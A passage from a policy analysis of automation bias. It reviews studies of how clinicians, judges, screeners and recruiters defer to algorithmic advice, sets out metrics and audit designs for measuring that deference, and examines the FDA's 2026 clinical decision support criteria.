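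That is the upper end, and lead author Kyra Wilson says people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious". But Wilson and colleagues also found that even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be swayed by them in some circumstances.

Wrong advice does much less damage in some other studies. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists examined cases both with and without an AI model. In 5,264 assisted observations, adopting a wrong AI answer made them less accurate only 12 times, or 0.2 percent. That percentage is so low mainly because the model was wrong only 120 times. The 12 cases are a tenth of its errors, still far below the rates in the flight simulator.

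*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides evidence from working clinics. It reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying its assessments. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not adopting the chatbot's content directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor can accept a chatbot's conclusion and write it up in her own words. And if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have done anyway, the notes would look the same whether they deferred or not.

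### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

People also reject good automated advice. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoid it, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and experimenters plan around it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of how workers use AI recommendations when others can see them do it, the researchers told participants in advance that the model was 85 percent accurate, so that one bad recommendation would not put them off.

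The same person can show automation bias and aversion at different times. A recruiter may trust a new tool completely, see it reject an obviously excellent candidate, and ignore it for the next month.

The most direct challenge to the idea that officials defer to algorithms comes from three experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. A 2012 review of 74 papers had called automation bias a fairly robust effect across fields, but hardly anyone had tested it in public administration. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to decide which teachers' contracts to renew. They received a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting the teacher's future performance. Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced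 the number, and others that a person had.

In every experiment, people were no more likely to follow the number when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the third, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as one sign of risk in benefit claims. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants wary, and that many participants in the earlier experiments had little experience of such systems. Pilots and doctors, by contrast, have often used reliable automation for years.

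These results count against the claim that people trust a number more because a machine produced it. They are weaker evidence about deference, because people who follow an algorithm and a human expert equally often might be deferring to both or to neither. The applicant being judged is also in the same position whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Klingbeil and colleagues included a group that received no advice, and a comparison with that group would show how much the advice changed people's choices.

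Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, some participants saw a traditionally Moroccan name on the teacher with the lowest predicted performance, while others saw only traditionally Dutch names. Participants were significantly more likely to act on the low prediction when the teacher's name was Moroccan. These participants were not civil servants, but Kazim and Tomlinson cite a similar pattern in real bail decisions in Kentucky. Albright found that judges there overrode an algorithm's recommendation in favor of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the new system more readily, but individual judges also treated moderate-risk defendants differently by race.

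A judge who overrides an algorithm mainly for Black defendants defers to it less than a colleague who always follows it, but does not make better decisions. Such cases complicate any rule that treats disagreement with a system as proof of independent judgment.

### Do explanations, warnings and training help?

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into two main kinds, both of which have had disappointing results. Designers can push users to weigh the evidence themselves, or help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

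Skitka tested several obvious remedies on 144 students in the flight simulator, some working alone and some in pairs. The average student followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. Telling students that they must check the aid did not significantly help either. Only teaching them about errors of commission and omission, and how to avoid them, worked. This group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it missed just as many unannounced events as the others. The EU's AI Act also relies partly on awareness, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Doctors in the Pakistani trial still showed automation bias after twenty hours of training, but without an untrained group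 the trial cannot show whether the training reduced it.

The evidence suggests that explaining automated advice mostly makes people more willing to agree with it, even though seeing the reasoning should help them spot flaws. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that combined several types of information, explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Dzindolet and colleagues found that even explaining why an aid might make mistakes increased trust in it,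 including when the trust was unwarranted.

The best case for explanations comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups and given twenty cases each. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw the brief diagnosis.

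| Form of the advice | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. Radiologists did reject wrong advice more often with the full reasoning than with the ranked list, whose first entry they followed four times out of five when it was wrong. But they did no better with the full reasoning than with a brief diagnosis. Step-by-step prompting also made GPT-4's own answers more accurate, which explains some of the improvement. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, although it remained in another analysis that adjusted for the model's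 accuracy. The comparison is also based on very few errors, since step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the twenty cases.

Citations let users check a model's answer against something other than its own explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier findings that explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a more troubling pattern in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with passages from the medical literature. The doctors rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to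 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 cases the doctor had started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Doctors abandoned their correct answer in only 2 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported the model, but in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive, so a doctor who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support. Still, this may explain why sources help in some studies and not in others. Checking a source protects the user if the source visibly fails to support a wrong answer. But a passage on the right disease and the right drug can seem to support a wrong answer when it doesn't, and a conscientious doctor who reads it may become more confident in the mistake.

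### What variable deference means for a scope rule

How much people defer to a tool depends on the combination of the tool, its users, their task and their workplace. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment all used the same model, but they followed its wrong answers about 30 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the format. Experience, workload and recent news can also change the rate, even if the software stays the same. A single laboratory test of a hiring tool therefore couldn't certify how much people will defer to it.

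The students in the flight simulator could check every instruction at a glance against gauges they knew to be perfect, yet they still followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. A law that exempted any tool whose output users can verify would have exempted the aid that gave those instructions. Users need to be able to check output to judge it independently, but a regulator cannot infer from that ability that they do check.

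A test of what users actually do avoids that mistake, but the result can depend on when it is done. If regulators had measured the Dutch civil servants' deference in the months after the scandal, the law might not have covered a system that the same officials would follow closely a few years later.

Lawmakers could instead presume deference from working conditions that tend to produce it. A recruiter is more likely to defer if she has hundreds of files to review, if checking a score takes much longer than accepting it, and if her employer questions her only when she disagrees with it. An employer knows these facts about its own workplace, and an inspector can verify most of them without knowing what the recruiter was thinking. The experiments broadly support such a presumption, but they give no basis for a precise limit, such as a maximum number of files per hour.

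Each party could then be responsible for what it controls. The employer would be responsible for working conditions and the vendor for the format. The vendor decides whether recruiters see a bare score, a ranked list or a page of reasoning, and it can test how each one affects their willingness to reject a wrong answer.

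## How deference is measured

A recruiter whose decisions match an AI tool's scores in nineteen cases out of twenty may be deferring to the tool or may agree with it independently. To tell which, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the score. They can ask her to record her own decision before she sees the score, or hide the score in randomly chosen cases. Employers seldom do either, so many workplace figures show only how often people agree with the tool. These rates are easy to collect, but they are also easy to mistake for rates of deference.

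### Measures based on records of decisions

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the tool's output. The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that the user rejects. If the tool makes a recommendation in every case and the user must accept or reject it, the two add up to 100 percent. Both require a record that links each output to the final decision on the same case. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring companies' use of AI from their software logs, explains that working systems often do not record the link needed to identify an override.

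Overrides are also hard to measure when a tool produces a score, because someone must decide which scores count as a recommendation to accept or reject. A recruiter who rejects an applicant with a score of 72 has overridden the tool if the company's pass mark is 70, but has agreed with it if the pass mark is 75. To compare two employers' override rates, a regulator would first have to settle what counts as a recommendation at each.

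Review time is the time between opening a case and deciding it, and measuring it requires only timestamps. A recruiter who confirms a rejection four seconds after opening a two-page résumé cannot have read it, so very short times are good evidence of deference. Long times are much weaker evidence that she reviewed it, since she may have left the file open while she was at lunch. Review time also doesn't detect strong automation bias, in which the recruiter reads the file but still follows the score.

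### Measures that need an earlier judgment

Other measures compare the user's final decision with one she made before seeing the advice. The switch fraction covers only the cases where her first decision differed from the tool's, and it is the share of those in which she changed to the tool's answer. For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

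If the recruiter first scores an applicant at 60, sees that the tool gives 80 and settles on 75, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its score. The weight is undefined when her first score equals the tool's, because the denominator is zero.

Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do:

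relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a correct answer / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows the tool scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person already agreed with the tool, because the final decision then doesn't show whether she relied on the tool or on her own judgment.

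### A worked example

Suppose a recruiter decides whether to interview each of 100 applicants, records her decisions, and only then sees the tool's recommendations. The recommendations match her decisions on 80 applicants, and she leaves those decisions unchanged. They differ on the other 20, where either her decision or the recommendation must be right because there are only two possible answers.

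| | Tool right, recruiter wrong at first | Tool wrong, recruiter right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 12 | 8 |
| Recruiter switches to the tool's answer | 9 | 3 |
| Recruiter keeps her own answer | 3 | 5 |

Her final decisions match the tool's on the original 80 applicants and on the 12 where she switched, so the agreement rate is 92 percent and the override rate 8 percent. The switch fraction is 12/20, or 60 percent. Relative AI reliance is 9/12, or 75 percent, and relative self-reliance is 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

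Without the tool, the reviewer would still have made 80 of the 92 decisions that matched its output, but the tool changed the outcome for the other 12 applicants. An inspector who saw only the 92 percent agreement rate might take her for a nominal reviewer, someone who approves outputs without examining them, while one who dismissed the agreement as coincidence would miss the tool's effect on those 12 applicants.

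The changes were mostly for the better. Of the 20 disputed decisions, she had 8 right before seeing the tool's answers and 14 right afterward (the 9 she corrected and the 5 she rightly kept). If she had always followed the tool, she would have had 12 right. She did better with the tool than either would have done alone, even though she switched to its answer in most of these cases. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often conflate how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. A deference test could still cover this tool, because its answers determine the outcome for some applicants.

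These percentages are based on few cases, however. A relative self-reliance of 62.5 percent among only eight applicants is compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 90 percent. Such figures are too imprecise for an auditor to use to rank two recruiters.

### Separating over-reliance from poor discrimination

The recruiter in the example made six mistakes among the 20 disputed applicants. She followed the tool three times when it was wrong and rejected its advice three times when it was right. She followed it 12 times and it was right 12 times, so her problem seems to be which recommendations she followed rather than how many.

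*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these problems. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, which in this example is the switch fraction. It then compares her results with those of an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, her first judgment and the AI's recommendation.

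The comparison uses a scale with two fixed points. The lower is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the human, which here gives 12 correct decisions out of 20. The upper is what the rational decision-maker would achieve. If the files contain enough information to tell who is right every time, that is 20. The distance between these points is 8 decisions, and Guo and colleagues express losses as fractions of it:

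- Reliance loss is the shortfall that even the rational decision-maker would suffer if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Two more recruiters show why the distinction matters. One follows the tool whenever they disagree. The other follows it in 12 of the 20 disagreements but picks the 12 at random, so she averages 10.4 correct decisions.

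| Recruiter | Reliance level | Correct out of 20 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 60% | 14 | 0% | 75% |
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it at random | 60% | 10.4 | 0% | 120% |

The original recruiter and the random one have the same agreement rate and the same switch fraction, but only the original recruiter is exercising any judgment. Both need to learn when the tool tends to fail, and telling them to trust it less would not help. The recruiter who always follows the tool does need to follow it less often, provided she can tell which recommendations to reject.

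Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the explanations failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

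The method is demanding because an auditor needs first judgments, correct answers and an estimate of how well a rational person could have done with the same files. If the files don't contain enough information to settle every case, the upper point falls below 20 and all the losses change. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating upper and lower bounds. That is reasonable in research, but a company could keep disputing the estimate if its legal duties depended on it. The method would be more useful for judging whether human review works at a company that the law already covers.

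Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found that they used several different concepts and metrics. Twenty recruited lay people or online workers, and about half did not use tasks that matched the participants' expertise. Most of the measures are also designed for advice that is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects. But a language model's written assessment of an applicant may have no single correct version, and a recruiter can adopt only part of it.

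### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created the closest thing to a test of deference in a real workplace. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, it also labeled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that the fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores.

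In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the scores that staff should have seen and compare them with staff decisions. The tool influenced the screeners. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label under the model's rules, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

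But the screeners also used their own judgment. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound, because social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of the underestimated reports, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

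This evidence about human review is encouraging and comes from trained staff making real decisions, but it does not give a deference rate. Screeners still investigated most of the reports that the fault had wrongly labeled mandatory, but some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the corrected score is only another prediction. The screeners were also well placed to catch errors, because they could see the correct records in the county's database even when the tool had used wrong ones, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after such a tool is introduced would catch as many errors, but they cannot tell from their data.

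### Judges and risk scores

American courts provide better evidence on how much a score changes decisions, because many judges receive a formal assessment of the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report interim results from this trial:

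| | Cases | Decisions that matched the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the assessment | 943 | 69.9% |
| Judge saw the assessment | 948 | 75.5% |

The software produced a recommendation for every case, so the researchers could measure how often the judge's decisions matched it, even in cases where the judge never saw it. Seeing the assessment raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Without the comparison group, an observer might have thought the judge was following the software three-quarters of the time. The assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and the software's recommendations alone tended to be worse than the judge's decisions.

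In the hiring example, randomized withholding would have shown 80 percent agreement without the tool and 92 percent with it. The 12-point difference corresponds to the 12 applicants whose outcomes changed, and the recruiter would not have had to record anything in advance. But this method measures only the net effect. If a score pushes some decisions toward its recommendation and others away from it, the two effects partly cancel out. The trial also cannot show which individual decisions changed.

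The override rate is a poor guide to the quality of human judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18 percent of the software's recommendations, including 12 percent of those to release a defendant and 54 percent of those to detain one. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same proportion of defendants, and nearly 70 percent made override decisions no better than random ones. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Good and bad judges overrode it at similar rates, so a regulator could not have used those rates to tell them apart.

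The software also influenced these judges more than the 54 percent suggests. The release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. People can reject most of a tool's recommendations of one kind and still let it influence many of their decisions.

Deference depends on the wording of the output as well as the prediction behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate, but did not change how risk was calculated. Albright compared changes in these cases with changes in high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, and adjusted for judges who had ignored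 the predictions until the policy required them to look. In cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

Albright argues that judges who follow a recommendation can expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime. The data fit that account but don't measure what judges feared. The finding suggests that adding "do not interview" to a hiring tool's low score could increase deference even if the score stays the same.

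Overall, judges seem to defer less than critics of these tools often assume. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. It also finds large gaps in research on how responses vary among judges. An average effect near zero could hide a few judges who follow the score almost every time.

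### Police, job centers and hospitals

Spain's police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic abuser will attack the same woman again. It scores the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the abuser used a weapon, and women with higher scores receive more protection. Officers can overrule the score, but they accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star as *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The system had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

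Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, concludes from the same 95 percent figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be true, but the agreement rate cannot show it. The software changes few decisions if officers working from the same answers would have chosen the same risk level without it in 90 percent of cases, but more than a third if they would have done so in only 60 percent. An officer who expects a score they disagree with might also change an answer on the questionnaire, and the records would show that as agreement.

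The investigation also found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk in a judicial review of 98 killings of women it had assessed. These deaths are a strong reason to worry about errors in the scores, and therefore about whether anyone checks them. They do not measure deference, because officers might have judged the same women safe without the software.

Poland's employment offices had an even lower override rate. From 2014 they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could receive. Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that officials changed the software's choice in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Doctors override software much more often. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computer alerts about drug safety.

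People can produce very high or very low override rates without thinking about each case. A doctor who sees dozens of irrelevant warnings a day may dismiss the next one without reading it, and an official with a long queue may accept a profile without reading the file. The rates alone therefore do not show that the doctors were thinking and the Polish officials were not. An override rate near zero is still a good reason to investigate, especially when the tool makes many errors, but it is not enough on its own to establish deference.

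### What a regulator could require

A regulator could start by requiring each employer to log the hiring tool's output, the software version, what the recruiter saw on screen, when she opened the file and what she decided. Storing these logs would cost little. Connecting the tool to the system that records the final decision would cost more, and *Adoption Telemetry* notes that someone would have to specify that connection separately for each workplace. Auditors also need a legal right to see the logs. From 2018 onward, Eticas repeatedly offered Spain's interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén, but the ministry did not act on the offer, so Eticas had to study the system from outside.

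Logs show agreement, override rates and review times. To measure the switch fraction, a regulator could require recruiters, in a random sample of cases, to record a decision before seeing the tool's score. The sample has to be fairly large because the switch fraction is calculated only from cases where the recruiter's first decision and the tool disagree. With the rates in the worked example, estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 disagreements, and therefore about 460 applicants. Reading their files at five minutes each would take about 38 hours. Estimating relative self-reliance equally well would take more than 1,100 applicants, because the tool wrongly contradicts the recruiter on only 8 in every 100.

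Recording a judgment first may also change the behavior the auditor wants to measure. A recruiter who normally decides from the score alone has no earlier judgment to record, so the audit makes her form one. Raees and Papangelis's list of measures that improved reliance in experiments includes forcing people to think before they accept advice. A company could therefore look better in the sample than it does on an ordinary day. If it made the procedure permanent, the improvement might last, which would be good for applicants, but the company would lose much of the time the tool saves.

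Randomized withholding partly avoids this problem because the recruiter works normally whenever she sees the score. The more strongly the tool influences decisions, the fewer cases a trial needs. A company would need about 130 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 80 to 92 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting the smaller effect in Wisconsin would take about 990 in each group, close to the number in the interim data. These figures hold only if cases are independent, so a trial in which a few recruiters make all the decisions would need more applicants. Small employers could not reach these numbers alone, but a vendor could run one trial across many customers.

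Withholding a useful tool also leads to more mistakes. In the worked example, the tool led to six more correct decisions per 100 applicants, so hiding it for 130 applicants would mean about eight more mistakes. That seems acceptable for a hiring tool with unproven benefits, but it would be harder to justify withholding a well-tested medical alert.

Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, which makes it hard to measure the quality of their decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment makes it possible to compare error rates anyway. Applied to hiring, the reasoning starts from this identity:

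wrong decisions = bad hires + good candidates rejected = bad hires + (all good candidates − good hires)

The employer cannot count all the good candidates. But if it randomly assigns applicants to two equal groups, both should contain about the same number of good candidates, so that number cancels when the employer subtracts one group's errors from the other's. The employer then needs to follow up only the people it hired. This works only if the tool affects performance solely through the hiring decision. For instance, a manager who knew that a new employee had a high score might give her better assignments, which would bias the comparison.

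The most direct way to find out whether recruiters catch errors is to plant some. An auditor could add invented applicants with obviously wrong scores and count how many the recruiter corrects. Airport security agencies similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. About 90 planted errors would measure the correction rate to within 10 percentage points, and reading the planted files would take less than eight hours. But recruiters will become suspicious if planted files are common. If only one file in fifty is a test, the audit needs 4,500 files, which is realistic for a large employer or a group of smaller ones.

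Planted errors should not affect real people. An auditor can delete an invented job applicant after the test, but giving a child-welfare screener a false score for a real family could leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would have been unethical to create the Allegheny errors as an experiment. Invented cases are safer, but they take screeners' attention away from real callers and may lack the details by which an experienced screener would recognize a real emergency.

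All these designs can mislead because people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before an election, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so public scrutiny increased deference without noticeably improving the decisions. Recruiters might instead reject a few recommendations to appear independent, which would raise the override rate without helping any applicant.

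A regulator can reduce this problem by spreading unannounced tests over the year and comparing each test period with the ordinary logs. If recruiters spend three minutes on a file during an audit and twenty seconds the month after, the audit result is weak evidence of how they usually decide.

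## Medical software and the independent-review test

Since December 2016, whether American law treats some medical software as a regulated device has depended partly on whether doctors can check its advice. Congress made this change in the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed certain clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about patients) from the legal definition of a medical device. Device makers often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling their products. Software outside the definition needs no permission, and the FDA may never see it.

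### The four criteria

Software falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria. The agency explains how it reads them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, 2026:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements of the body.
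2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the intent is not for her to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

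The fourth criterion is an independent-review test, and the third contains a weaker deference test. The FDA interprets the third criterion to cover software that informs or influences a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. Software that lists treatment options meets this criterion, even if it ranks them, but software that gives a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not.

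The Act also excludes from the exemption any software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device. The health secretary can bring an exempt function back under regulation, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the doctor needs to see

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, and by listing the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it, including what data they relied on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should identify relevant information that is missing or unexpected, such as a laboratory result that the software could not find.

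Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program counts as a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. One program is for cancer and the other for depression, but they could run on the same code. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then return a ranked list of approved treatments. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and identifies the closest matches to the patient, so it is not a device. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

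How developers built the software matters much less. The FDA mentions expert panels, statistical modeling and machine learning as methods a developer might describe, and rules out none of them. But the developer of a trained model has more to explain. In another FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails the test because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most for that patient.

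### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, considered time pressure under the third criterion as well as the fourth, and discussed automation bias under the third. It also treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, which meant that many ordinary risk calculators failed the third criterion.

In the 2026 version, the FDA considers time pressure only under the fourth criterion, where it also discusses automation bias. The FDA reasons that people over-rely on software more when they must act urgently, because they have no time to weigh other information. Both ideas fit better there, since they concern whether a doctor can review advice rather than what form it takes. The agency published the 2026 version on January 6 and reissued it on January 29 to delete some leftover references to time pressure.

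The other change is a policy of enforcement discretion, under which the FDA does not intend to enforce the law's requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Officials explained at a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the policy can also apply to software that gives a single risk score. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy without a change in the statute.

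Before this change, a developer could have stayed within the exemption by adding options that no sensible doctor would choose. The new policy removes that incentive, but its condition is loose. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, even though several drugs can often treat the same infection. If the software has already ruled out the alternatives, it has done much of the judging that was supposed to be the doctor's.

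The evidence that ranked lists are safer than single answers is also mixed. Albright's bail study suggests that an explicit recommendation can move decisions more than a prediction alone, but radiologists in Spitzer's study followed wrong advice far more often when it was at the top of a ranked list than when it was given as a brief diagnosis.

### One risk score, two time horizons

The FDA's clearest example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The program meets the first two criteria because it uses no images or signals, and a single blood test result counts as medical information. It fails the third because it gives one specific output. If a single score is clinically appropriate and doctors can review its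 basis, the enforcement policy applies.

Suppose the developer changes only the time period, so that the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours. FDA officials explained that this version fails the fourth criterion because the doctor has too little time to consider the basis of the recommendation. The policy allows software to fail the third criterion but not the fourth, so the program must follow the rules for devices.

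| Version of the program | What decides its status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk | Fails criterion 3 only | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Long-term risk, adding genetic data of no established relevance | Fails criteria 1 and 2 | Device under FDA oversight |
| Risk within 24 hours | Fails criterion 4 | Device under FDA oversight |

The two programs can use the same mathematics. If risk were constant over time, a 20 percent chance of an event over ten years would be equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 16,000 over the next 24 hours, and a developer could convert one figure into the other with a line of code. A definition based on technique therefore could not separate the programs. The FDA separates them because a doctor can discuss a ten-year risk at the next appointment, but may have to act on a warning about the next 24 hours before she has checked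 anything.

The criterion is how soon the professional has to decide, and 24 hours is not a fixed limit. Officials added that software predicting harm within that period does not necessarily fail the test, and that use in an intensive care unit does not determine the result either. On the same basis, the guidance distinguishes software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain from software that does so for back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

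Gary Weissman, a doctor and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that much evidence supports this line. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, he pointed out that the FDA assumes clinicians cannot adequately review advice in an emergency. He said that neither a "time-critical emergency" nor understanding the basis of a recommendation has a clear definition. The experiments support some of this criticism. In Rosbach's experiment, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates worse when they did.

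It makes sense for a scope rule to consider how much time a doctor has. A doctor with ten seconds cannot read a validation study, however clearly the developer wrote it. But having enough time doesn't guarantee that a doctor will read it.

### Images, signals and patients

The American rule is a hybrid, because two of its conditions have little to do with whether a particular user can check the advice. The first criterion depends on the type of input. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern is a device. The FDA admits that the two lie on a continuum.

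A program that checks five successive intervals between heartbeats for signs of a heart condition and only suggests follow-up testing is a device, but one that takes a diagnosis of the same condition from a written report and ranks the treatments can be exempt. This is odd, because the second program may well have more influence over what happens to the patient.

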